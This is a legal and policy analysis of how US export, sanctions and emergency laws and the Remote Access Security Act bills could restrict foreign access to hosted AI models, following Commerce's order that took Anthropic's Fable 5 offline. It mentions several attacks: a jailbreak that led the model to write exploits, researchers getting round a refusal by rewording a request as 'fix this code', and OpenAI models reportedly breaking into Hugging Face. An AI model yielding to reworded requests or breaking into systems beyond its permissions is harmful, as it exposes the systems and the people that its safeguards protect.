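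To ban serving foreigners generally, the government would have to use a law other than ECRA, most obviously IEEPA, the sanctions law. Once the President declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he may "prohibit" transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. A foreign customer's subscription is such an interest. The February 2026 tariff decision does little to weaken this power, because IEEPA expressly mentions prohibiting transactions.

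Treasury, which administers most sanctions, has already used the act against hosted software. In June 2024 it barred Americans from supplying anyone in Russia with cloud-based services for certain business-management, design and manufacturing software. The ban, which gave companies three months to comply, covered the service itself, so Treasury did not have to decide whether a customer there received a copy of the software.

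An emergency order could be much quicker. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and later Presidents have renewed it. If lawyers had a draft ready, the White House could issue a new order under that emergency in a weekend.

However, IEEPA does not let the President restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 to protect materials such as books and films, then widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. An answer from Fable 5 is text, so the exemption seems at first to protect nearly everything the model produces.

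TikTok's users and its owner relied on this exemption in 2020, when Commerce tried to ban transactions that kept the video app running in the United States. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings, not videos. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania rejected that argument because the bans would have cut Americans off from foreign videos and foreigners from American ones. The judges blocked the bans, and the Biden administration later withdrew the order behind them.

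Treasury would have an argument it lacked in the TikTok cases. In several of its sanctions programs, the exemption covers only material that was "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A TikTok video exists before anyone watches it, whereas Fable 5 generates its answer after the customer asks. On this view, the customer is commissioning work, as he would from a consultant. But Congress widened the exemption in 1994 because it thought Treasury had read it too narrowly, and a judge might find this interpretation too narrow as well.

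The outcome would depend partly on how much the President tried to ban. An order against providing exploit code would look like a restriction on a dangerous service, but a ban on all foreign use would also stop summaries of *Middlemarch*, which the government would struggle to argue are not information. The exemption has an exception for some material that export law already controls, but a government that had just lost on whether access is an export could not easily use that exception for access as a whole.

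Courts would also defer less to the executive than they would under ECRA. IEEPA does not exempt Treasury or Commerce from the APA, so a laboratory could ask a judge to examine the jailbreak itself.

The President could instead require providers to learn who their customers are. In January 2021 the President, also acting under IEEPA, ordered Commerce to write customer identification rules for companies that rent out processors and storage, known as infrastructure as a service. Commerce took three years to publish a proposal. USCBC, a trade group for American companies that do business in China, objected that malicious actors can supply valid identification that raises no suspicion. The proposal applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, so it did not cover a finished model like Fable 5. To cover such a model, Commerce would need to write a new rule, and the President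 might need to issue a new order.

### The supply chain order and the Defense Production Act

Two other laws often come up in discussions of AI and national security, but neither fits this problem well.

The technology supply chain order, which President Trump signed in May 2019, lets Commerce block dealings in communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. Commerce used it in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software in the United States. It could also ban a Chinese model that Americans use. The order does not cover foreigners' use of Fable 5, because Fable 5 is an American model.

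The Defense Production Act lets the President direct American industry for national defense. He can make companies fill government orders first, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The word "services" could cover a hosted model. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to restrict exports of masks and medical gloves so that American hospitals would have enough.

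The Defense Production Act is meant to secure supply. Masks were scarce, and every mask exported left one fewer for Americans. A foreigner who queries Fable 5 uses only a little computing time that an American could have used. The government could argue, correctly, that computing is scarce, but that would not explain why it should cut off foreign access to one dangerous model while the same processors serve foreigners another. Using the act to suppress a product would invite a lawsuit the government could easily lose. Most of the act also expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

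The Defense Production Act is more useful for getting information. In 2023 the Biden administration used its authority under the act to survey industry to require developers to report on their largest models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but he or a successor could impose a similar requirement. Officials would know more about a model before a crisis, though they could not use a survey to stop anyone from using it.

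### The voluntary review

President Trump signed the executive order behind the voluntary review on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order gives officials up to 30 days for the review, which looks mainly at cyber capabilities. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the order expressly creates no licensing or clearance requirement. Because participation is voluntary, the government needs little legal authority to run the review, and a ruling about exports would not affect it.

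A developer can agree to more than the government could compel with any of its other tools. It can delay a release for Americans as well as foreigners, limit a model to named organizations, or share test results that the government could not otherwise get quickly. OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 shows what voluntary agreements can achieve, but it is weak evidence that developers cooperate freely, because reports of the government's request appeared on June 25, while Lutnick's letter was still keeping Fable 5 offline.

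The public knows little about how the program works. The White House says it finished the framework on August 1, but according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), it has described the contents only in general terms. It has not named the participating companies or given a legal basis. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the records in August and sued Commerce, Treasury and two White House offices for them on September 1. Allen, writing for the group, argues that officials are now choosing which products companies may release and who may use them. That overstates the case if companies can decline to take part, which the records might show.

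The threat of a letter has probably made developers more willing to work with the government. Kessler implied as much in July when he mentioned his "tools". In late June, HSF Kramer suggested that cooperation might serve companies better than suing. If a court had ruled that Commerce could not shut off foreign access, a company's lawyers might give different advice.

Developers would still have some reasons to cooperate. Government testers may know of threats that a developer doesn't, and a developer that has had its model reviewed will get less blame if something goes wrong. The government is also a large customer, and it can be slow to approve other things a developer wants, such as licenses for chips overseas. But a month's delay is expensive when competitors release new models every few weeks. Developers would most likely keep sharing models for testing but resist requests to hold one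 back, especially if a rival had refused.

A review before release also does not settle who decides what to do when someone finds a problem later, as the June episode showed. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic gave officials a preview of the model before release and worked with them on its risks. Amazon's researchers still found the jailbreak afterward, and Anthropic and the government could not agree on what to do about it.

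### A dangerous flaw found on a Friday

These tools differ most in an emergency. The times below assume that officials already have a competent draft, which would not always be true.

| Tool | What it reaches | How soon it could act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about particular answers | Answers containing controlled technology | Hours | Commerce has to identify the technology, and filters make mistakes |
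| Control on weights | Copies of the model | Hours by letter, weeks or months by rule | Does not stop queries |
| Chip rule (§ 744.24) | Large-scale computing abroad for companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Months | Does not reach servers in the United States |
| Notice to US persons (§ 744.6) | Services that could help certain weapons programs or military-intelligence users | Hours | Hard to extend to ordinary foreign customers |
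| IEEPA order | Services to any foreign persons the President names | Days, though often months | Exemption for informational materials |
| Supply chain order | Foreign adversaries' technology in the United States | Months | Does not cover American models used abroad |
| Defense Production Act | Services the President allocates to national defense | Days or weeks | Built for shortages |
| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the developer accepts, including limits on Americans | Hours | The developer can refuse |

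Suppose researchers show Commerce a way of wording prompts that makes a public model, hosted on servers in Oregon, write working attacks on software used in hospitals. The method is not yet public. The developer thinks the researchers are exaggerating and refuses to take the model down. Under the court's ruling, Commerce cannot simply order the developer to stop serving foreigners.

Officials would keep talking to the developer, because an agreement would be the fastest fix and the only one that covered everybody. While they talked, Commerce could send a letter requiring a license for attack code of this type. The developer could comply without a perfect filter by refusing all computer security questions that night, which would annoy many legitimate users, and then building a more precise filter over the following weeks. If the filter worked, foreign customers could keep using the model for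 everything else.

Commerce could add a notice under § 744.6 about customers with links to military intelligence in China, Russia and the other listed countries. Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse to serve users in China and Russia, so the people Commerce worried about would be using false names or addresses in other countries. The notice would mainly push developers to check suspicious accounts more carefully.

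Controls on weights and chips would have no effect that weekend, because the weights would not be transferred and the processors would already be in Oregon.

If the developer refused to install a filter, or its filter failed, the President could sign an IEEPA order on Saturday barring foreign use of the model. The developer would probably sue, and courts can move quickly. In September 2020 a judge in Washington heard TikTok's case on a Sunday morning and blocked a ban on new downloads that evening, a few hours before it was due to begin. The government would have a better case with evidence of a working attack on hospitals, but it would have to show a judge that evidence, at least in private.

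The order might also do less collateral harm than Lutnick's. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A developer that had collected this information could cut off foreigners and leave Americans connected. But some of the danger from this flaw would remain, because an attacker in Ohio could still use the model against a hospital there, and so could a foreign attacker with an Ohio customer's password.

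## If a court accepts the theory: how far the power would reach

If Commerce wins only because the court finds that the June order did not plainly exceed its power, officials can send the same letter to any laboratory, but the meaning of "export" remains open. That question could return to court as soon as BIS fines someone for answering a Canadian's prompts, because ECRA allows ordinary court review of civil penalties.

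Commerce would gain much more if a court held that letting a foreign person use a hosted model is an "export" under ECRA. The court might do so while upholding a fine or a conviction, and the cases below start from such a holding.

Even if a court accepts the theory, most foreign use would need no license, because most American exports need none. A company needs a license when the Commerce Control List restricts the item for its destination, when the rules restrict the recipient or the use, or when BIS has sent the company a letter requiring one. Some of those restrictions already apply to ordinary software, so the holding would also affect companies that have nothing to do with AI.

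### Who would need a license

Anthropic could go on serving a Fable 5 customer in Toronto until BIS added a new entry to the control list or sent a letter, because the list has had no entry for AI models since BIS deleted the one for weights in November. Most entries exempt Canada, but a letter like Lutnick's would cover the customer the same day. That letter applied to "any destination worldwide" as well as to any foreign person. Read literally, it also stopped Anthropic from serving an American tourist in Toronto, so even a perfect check of passports would not have been enough to comply.

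A Brazilian student who uses the model in Boston is a harder case for Commerce, because nothing leaves the country. The court would also have to find that access releases or transfers technology or source code to her. If it found that, a letter or a new entry could require Anthropic to get a license. Under an entry that exempted Canada, Anthropic would not need a license for her if she had become a permanent resident of Canada before coming to Boston.

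The ruling would matter less for a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights. Commerce can already argue that showing her the weights is a release, and it could require a license by letter or by restoring the deleted entry. The access theory would also cover her foreign colleagues who use the model to write code but never open the weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that models inside a laboratory may be more capable than the public versions and may lack their safeguards. It recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use to log access, screen staff and secure their buildings. A laboratory would have time to prepare such a plan for a rule with a start date, but not for a letter that takes effect on a Friday evening. Rozenshtein worries more that, in the long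 run, such controls could make it very difficult for American laboratories to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

The fourth case involves a program for designing computer chips. The control list has covered software for designing one advanced type of transistor since 2022, and an American company needs a license to send that software to China. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai uses the program on a server in California. Under BIS's cloud opinions, that is not an export, provided that she receives no code, license key or controlled technology, as Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. After the holding, the company would need a license before her next login, even if BIS had sent it no notice.

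The Entity List would extend the theory's reach to ordinary software. For many of the companies on the list, BIS requires a license for everything subject to the EAR, including software that has no entry of its own on the control list. An employee of a listed company who edits a spreadsheet in an American online program would be receiving an export. BIS would probably have to write an exception quickly or leave much of the software industry in violation. A court could try to confine its holding to AI models, but it would have to explain why using a model delivers the item to the user and using a spreadsheet program does not.

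In the last case, Anthropic keeps a copy of Fable 5 in a data center in Frankfurt. Sending the weights there is an export whether or not the access theory is right. American items remain subject to the EAR abroad, so under the theory a query from Paris would be a "reexport" from Germany to France, and one from Berlin could be a transfer within Germany. Lutnick's letter named both, so Anthropic could not have avoided the letter by moving its servers abroad.

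A French company's own model, served from France, would normally be outside the rules. BIS could try to cover it with a rule on foreign products made with American technology, as the Diffusion Rule did for some weights, or it could control the chips. Since November, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Morrison Foerster describes an exclusion, subject to reporting, for recipients with an American headquarters or parent, so an American laboratory could build in Singapore more easily than a local rival could.

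### Checking customers, and the price of a mistake

Deciding whether a particular answer contains controlled technology can take an expert hours, as Just Security explains, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can falsify. The access theory would make the expert's review unnecessary, since every answer from a named model would count. But it would make checking users much harder, because a provider would have to establish the nationality and location of everyone, including people with everyday questions.

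Good faith would not be a complete defense, because civil liability under the EAR does not depend on fault. A company can owe a penalty for serving a foreigner who showed it a convincing forged passport. Just Security likewise says that, under the output theory, a developer does not automatically escape liability when a user tricks its model with a jailbreak.

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The fixed amount dates from January 2025. The White House budget office (OMB) canceled the 2026 inflation adjustment because a government shutdown had left it without the necessary price data, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. For a $20 subscription, the fixed amount would apply because it is greater. If BIS counted one violation for each of 10,000 foreign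 subscribers, the maximum would be about $3.7 billion, and BIS could try to count each prompt as a separate violation.

BIS usually settles for far less than the maximum penalty. FedEx paid $500,000 over 53 alleged violations, or less than $10,000 each. But a laboratory's lawyers would have to plan for the maximum, and BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. Those risks make Anthropic's decision in June to cut off everyone look sensible.

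Many people use a model without knowing it. Suppose a travel company in Ohio builds a booking assistant on Anthropic's API, and a customer in Lima, Peru, asks it about hotels. Anthropic sends the answer to the travel company, which sends it on to the customer. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending, which here is probably the travel company. That company may have no export lawyer and may not know which model wrote the answer.

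Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for such connections in internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. Some software switches automatically to a provider's newest model, so a business could begin using a restricted one without changing its own code. The firm also warns that a cloud provider may keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the customer acts to stop it. Mayer Brown expects the risk to extend beyond the large laboratories to any company with an AI-driven cloud product, especially a security tool that finds software flaws.

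### No published standard, deadline or hearing

Even if a court ruled for Commerce, a company facing these penalties would still not know in advance which models need a license. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the public learned of the June order from Anthropic, not the government, and that no developer could have planned for it. The House members also asked Lutnick for a timeline and for the name of whoever would decide when to lift the restriction. ECRA did not require him to settle either before he sent the letter.

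The President also would not have to treat similar models alike. Anthropic's tests suggested that several competing models could do what had alarmed officials, yet Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. Officials may have had a good reason, such as a difference in the models' other abilities. But without a published threshold, a competitor could not tell whether its own model would be restricted.

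The EAR set time limits for deciding a license application, but an is-informed letter can stay in force indefinitely. ECRA guarantees a company a hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty, so the surest way for a laboratory to get one is to disobey the letter and be charged. Commerce also skipped interagency review in June, which removed another chance for somebody to object.

Defenders of the order can reply that an emergency power has to work this way. Publishing Commerce's evidence would show attackers how to get past the safeguards, and a week's notice would give them a week to collect exploits. Loveless' argument for stopping the export first depends on this kind of risk. A letter can also come before a general rule. Just Security notes that Commerce's letters about chips have often preceded broader public restrictions.

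That is a good argument for keeping the jailbreak secret and for acting quickly on the first night, but it is much weaker by the second week. Commerce could have published the level of ability that worried it without describing the technique, and it could have formally heard Anthropic's case once the models were offline. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies, which leaves officials with emergency controls and private pressure.

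### What the June order cost

The controls first hurt people who use these models to protect computer systems. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, reports that Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review flawed code for security problems, and that they got past the safeguard by asking it to "fix this code." Moussouris considered these requests ordinary for defenders and concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity." Attackers also lost Fable 5, but they could turn to Chinese models that American export controls do not cover.

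Allied countries also lost access to the models. Axios reported that the shutdown had "stunted" their cyber capabilities. Britain had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, and then lost access too. When Commerce allowed Mythos 5 back on June 26, Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations, so allied agencies apparently had to wait. CEPA expects allied governments to conclude that Washington can cut off any American model they depend on, immediately and without recourse.

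The order also undercut the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had created in July 2025. The program packages chips, software and models for sale to friendly countries and promises the chosen companies faster export licenses and help with federal credit. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the program's strategy "no longer relevant" to those making decisions. An unnamed industry source predicted that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI. The White House said it was balancing innovation against national security. Applications to the program were due on June 30, the day Lutnick withdrew the last of the controls.

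Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the same article, was calmer. He thought the episode might be a one-off and that the program was still worth joining, though companies would need a backup in case part of their system disappeared. A court ruling for Commerce would make it harder to believe that the episode was a one-off, since buyers would know that the government could lawfully do it again.

Much less is known about whether customers left for models made elsewhere. CEPA says that Chinese competitors gained ground but gives no figures, and the other warnings are predictions, several from people with a commercial interest. Eighteen days is a short time to replace a supplier, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models or those of its American competitors. A foreign bank or ministry is more likely to keep its American model and pay for a second one that Washington cannot switch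 off. That would be hard to see in sales figures for a year or two.

### The free speech challenge

Even a definitive ruling on the word "export" would leave the First Amendment question open. The best-known precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software. EFF, the digital rights group that backed one of those cases, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* goes further than the cases do, arguing that code is speech, that AI models are code, and that the government therefore may not control them.

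Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. They held that the export license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes a speaker get permission first. It gave officials too much discretion and provided neither a firm deadline nor adequate court review. The judges did not decide whether object code is speech. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never produced a decision. The panel's reasoning may still persuade judges, but it does not bind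 them.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Commerce told him he could export the code freely in a printed book but needed a license to put it online. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government's security interest in those functions could justify regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

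Neither case fits a hosted model well. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their code, while Anthropic keeps Fable 5's weights secret and sells access to the model. Hardly anyone could read the weights as an explanation of an idea, either. A laboratory that wanted to publish its weights would be closer to Bernstein's position, though it would still have to show that a file of numbers expresses something.

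The model's answers are a better basis for a claim because they are mostly ordinary prose, but it is less clear whose speech they are. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) draws on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a designer to create wedding websites with a message she rejected. The websites counted as her expression because she made each one to order. Fable 5's answers are also made to order, and Anthropic trains the model to answer in some ways and not others, but no employee chooses the words. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared" to call a chatbot's output speech.

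She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, which may be a safer argument. The student in Boston has First Amendment rights while living in the United States. The man in Toronto probably has none, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad cannot claim them. Anthropic would have to rely on its own right to speak to him.

If a court found protected speech, Commerce could still win on a narrow order. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar Americans from giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even when the help consisted entirely of words. A ban on writing exploits for Russian military intelligence looks at least as easy to defend. An order broad enough to bar telling a Canadian about *Middlemarch* looks harder to defend, because it would restrict a great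 deal of harmless speech to prevent a small amount of dangerous help.

Procedure could matter as much as breadth. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a censor who reviews films before release must decide quickly, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly. The June letter had no end date, and ECRA blocks most court review. Commerce would reply that it was regulating what a program can do, not what anyone says, and that the Supreme Court has not required all of *Freedman*'s safeguards for licensing rules that don't depend on content. That reply is weaker if Commerce issued the order because of what Fable 5 might write about software flaws. The laboratory therefore probably has its best chance against a total ban with no deadline, and it would lose much of that advantage if Commerce limited the order to attack code and set a date for reviewing the order.

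### Whether Congress would limit the power

If the power survived these challenges, Commerce could use it without a new law from Congress. ECRA has no expiration date, so supporters would never have to ask for a renewal. Members who wanted a deadline or a hearing would have to pass a new law, probably over the objections of a President who wanted to keep the power. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

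Members of both parties have criticized how Commerce acted, but that does not mean they oppose the power itself. Two Republicans signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected in July to making policy through private letters. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also signed the June letter, yet in August his office posted *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) on his website, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, pressed Kessler on why BIS had not made more use of its powers over technology supply chains. In January, the House had voted overwhelmingly to give Commerce more authority over remote access.

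Congress would more likely try to influence how BIS uses the power through the agency's budget than repeal it. S&P Global reports that BIS wants $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. Congress could attach conditions to that money, such as requiring BIS to report on every letter it sends to an AI developer. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked Kessler whether Congress should scrutinize the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

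## What the remote access bills would and would not cover

If a court held that using a hosted model is not an export, Congress could still let Commerce regulate that use by amending ECRA. Two bills would do this by adding "remote access" to the activities Commerce can license, alongside exports. The U.S. House passed its *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683) in January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) (S. 3519) has much of the same wording but defines remote access so narrowly that Commerce could not have used it to stop anyone from querying Fable 5. Under the House bill, Commerce could have stopped nearly everyone the June order covered.

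### One name, two definitions

Both bills amend ECRA section by section to add remote access to what the President controls, what Commerce may license and what it may punish. How far these additions reach depends on how each bill defines "remote access."

| | U.S. House text, H.R. 2683 | U.S. Senate text, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US jurisdiction in ECRA | Items on the Commerce Control List |
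| Users | Any foreign person | Governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies based there or with a parent based there, and people under those governments' jurisdiction |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| Commerce's finding | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" to either, through software |
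| State of mind | At least negligence | Not mentioned |
| Penalties | ECRA's existing fines, prison terms and bans | The same |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

According to Latham & Watkins, BIS generally takes the House's phrase about jurisdiction to mean everything subject to the EAR, which includes all items in the United States, American items anywhere, and some foreign products with American content. On that reading, the phrase covers an online spreadsheet program as well as Fable 5.

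Both bills would also let Commerce bar someone convicted of an export crime from providing remote access. A chipmaker could tolerate such a ban, but a laboratory that sells abroad only through its API would lose its foreign business.

The House bill needs to make clearer whose state of mind counts. Its definition covers access by a foreign person "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", which could describe the user or the provider. If a Russian officer opened an account with an excellent forged passport, he would know what he was doing, but Anthropic might not even have been negligent. If the officer's state of mind counts, Anthropic could still owe a civil penalty, as it could for an ordinary export. If Anthropic's counts, the company would have a defense that present law does not provide. The bill does not change the existing standard for criminal charges.

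### The June order under the House bill

Lutnick would have had to determine that the use of Fable 5 could pose a serious risk, which he could have done the same Friday based on Amazon's report. He would not have needed an entry on the control list or any link to a particular country's military intelligence.

The bills would cover the customer in Toronto, because he is a foreign person who reaches the model over the internet. They would also cover the Brazilian student in Boston, as long as the server is somewhere else, and Commerce would no longer have to argue that the model's answers reveal source code to her. Most of Anthropic's foreign staff would be covered too, since they also reach the models over a network. Because a finding applies to the item and not the user, a single finding on Fable 5 would let Commerce require a license for all of them, including the Canadian with the menu.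 The American tourist in Toronto would be free to use the model, although Lutnick's letter, read literally, cut him off.

A laboratory could still argue that a customer has access to a text box and not to the model, because the House did not define "access to an item". That would probably fail, because the bill's definition of remote access refers to the internet and to "the use of the item". Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* gives software as a service as an example of what BIS could regulate. The U.S. Congress text of the 2024 version was clearer, because it covered access "to use the functions of the item", which describes what an API customer does. When Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsors the bill, reintroduced it in 2025, it covered "any other form of access" that Commerce specified by regulation, according to CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security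 Act*. The House dropped that clause before the vote, and a laboratory would cite the deletion as a sign that members did not want Commerce to decide what access means.

ECRA has a paragraph on notifying individual companies that they need a license, and both bills also extend it to remote access. Congress would therefore approve both the is-informed letter for hosted services and the power behind it. BIS would have to amend its own rules first, because the clause Lutnick used covers only exports, reexports and transfers. Latham & Watkins expects BIS to write regulations on which items need a license and how it will review applications. BIS could still make these rule changes quickly.

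The House bill has few procedural limits. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about regulations it expects to issue, but this would not cover a letter to one company, which is not a regulation. The bill also states that the committees need not approve anything. Neither bill changes the section of ECRA that blocks ordinary court review. A laboratory that sued would get the same narrow review as before and would lose its best argument, which is about the meaning of "export", but it could still bring constitutional claims.

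### The June order under the Senate bill

The Senate bill would not cover Fable 5, for several independent reasons. One is that the control list has had no entry for an AI model since November. This is the easiest obstacle to remove, because BIS can add a new entry at any time.

A bigger obstacle is that S. 3519 covers only infrastructure as a service, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it. NIST has separate categories for platforms, where customers build or run their own programs with the provider's tools, and for finished software. Fable 5 is finished software, whether people reach it through a chat window or an API, because they cannot run their own programs on Anthropic's machines. The Senate bill would therefore not cover Fable 5 even if BIS listed every model in the country.

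The bill requires access "through a cloud infrastructure service", and a Fable 5 customer has not rented one. That requirement would still apply if Commerce pointed out that the processors running the model are on the control list and that every prompt uses them.

The bill's list of users is also much shorter than Lutnick's. It leaves out hospitals in Toronto and even some of the people he said he was worried about, since the clause he cited also covers military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela. Being Brazilian would be enough to exclude the student in Boston, and so would being in the United States. It is less clear whether the bill covers a Chinese citizen who lives in Toronto. It applies to anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of the Chinese government, and China claims some authority over its citizens abroad, but the sponsors may have meant only people in China.

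Commerce would also have to find that use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk. That wording requires a record of harm or near harm, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. One of the sponsors' examples is training a model that automatically finds and exploits software flaws across a wide range of targets, which is close to what officials feared from Mythos 5. But the example concerns training such a model. Under S. 3519, Commerce could require a license before a Chinese company rented American processors to build a model like Mythos 5, but could do nothing if the same company asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 for an exploit.

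The sponsors wrote the bill in December 2025, six months before the order, with chips in mind. It would still be useful for chips because BIS's November rule does not cover processors that stay in Virginia, while the Senate bill would let Commerce require a license when a company in Shanghai rents them.

The Senate bill could leave Commerce in a weaker position on models than it is in today. It would put "provision of remote access" beside "export" throughout ECRA, and a judge would ask why Congress needed the new phrase if exports already included access. The judge might also ask why Congress would limit the new power to people tied to four countries, and end it after ten years, if Commerce could already require a license for everyone. This argument would be much stronger once the bill was law than while it was pending. The drafters could prevent the problem by adding a sentence that preserves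 whatever authority Commerce already has. Neither bill contains one, though Commerce would hardly need it under the House version.

### Why a renter should not get what a buyer is denied

The supporters' case is strong for chips. A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best processors can rent the same ones in another country and train the same model. In the House debate, Huizenga said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 processors, which would increase its supply of advanced AI computing by about 60% in 2026. If that is even roughly right, a ban on shipping chips stops much less than its designers hoped.

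The argument is weaker for a hosted model. Nobody can buy Fable 5's weights, so a customer in Toronto is not getting around a ban by paying for access. Commerce could make the cases parallel by requiring a license to export the weights, but renting a model would still give the customer less than owning it. Someone who rents a processor can run anything on it, while someone who queries Fable 5 gets answers that have passed through Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic can close the account. A thief with the weights could try to train the safeguards away. There may still be good reasons to restrict access to a dangerous model, but they have to be based on what it can do through the API, not on the comparison between renting and buying.

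Hardly anyone in the House debate seems to have considered this. The speakers talked mainly about chips and China. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and a cosponsor, told the House that remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That is the definition in the Senate bill, S. 3519, which Senator McCormick's office (2025) had described in very similar words a few weeks earlier. The House bill covered every foreign person, so some of the 369 members who voted for it may have thought they were approving something much narrower. A court would apply the words they passed, but a laboratory's lawyers would certainly quote Baumgartner to argue for the narrower reading.

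### What worries cloud companies and their lawyers

Cloud companies built their compliance procedures on BIS's opinions. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could significantly disrupt those procedures. The firm expects providers to need better customer checks and records for individual transactions.

Those checks cost money and require customers to hand over personal information, concerns that Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) mentions. The industry has resisted a similar idea before. When the Biden administration wanted cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, Amazon helped lead a report criticizing the plan, according to The Record. That plan targeted hackers who rent servers, but it would have required much the same paperwork.

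Trade lawyers worry more about how much the House left for BIS to decide. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill names no countries or items, so BIS could regulate a wide range of products or only a few. A data center operator signing a five-year contract today cannot know which BIS will choose. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies plan for losing a cloud service while a license application is pending, and address that possibility in new contracts.

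Supporters could answer that ECRA already works this way for goods, and most exports still need no license. That is a fair reply for ordinary software, since BIS has no obvious reason to require licenses for spreadsheet software. It is less reassuring for AI laboratories, because Commerce has already shown how it might use a broad power over models.

The Senate sponsors took some of these complaints into account. Their bill would require Commerce to publish, within a year of enactment, a report on protecting privacy, reducing compliance costs and speeding up license reviews. Commerce would also have to hold a public roundtable with the industry while preparing the report. The House bill has no similar requirements.

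### What a drafter would have to change

IAPS separates the choice of which items a bill covers from the choice of which services it covers. Congress can cover only AI chips, everything on the control list, or everything subject to the EAR. For services, it can cover only infrastructure, add platforms, or add finished software as well. The House bill covers everything subject to the EAR and all three kinds of service. The Senate bill covers everything on the control list, but only for infrastructure services.

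IAPS recommends keeping the Senate's limit to items on the control list but also covering platforms. A Chinese company can train a model on a managed service, where the provider looks after the machines, and S. 3519 would not cover that. The proposed wording covers services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model".

The word "operate" could make the bill cover hosted models by accident. IAPS regards access to a finished model as a software service, which its proposal does not cover. But if someone who sends prompts to Fable 5 is "operating" it, Commerce could argue that a customer in Shanghai is using listed chips through a covered service. A drafter who wanted to cover only computing power should define the word or delete it.

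IAPS doesn't oppose covering models. It thinks that including software services could be a chance to set out what BIS may and may not do, so that officials rely less on powers that fit models badly. To make S. 3519 reach Fable 5 on purpose, a drafter would have to make these changes:

- add hosted AI models to the covered services;
- put the models on the control list, or drop the requirement that an item be on it;
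- replace "has demonstrated a serious risk" with a test that Commerce can meet before anyone gets hurt.

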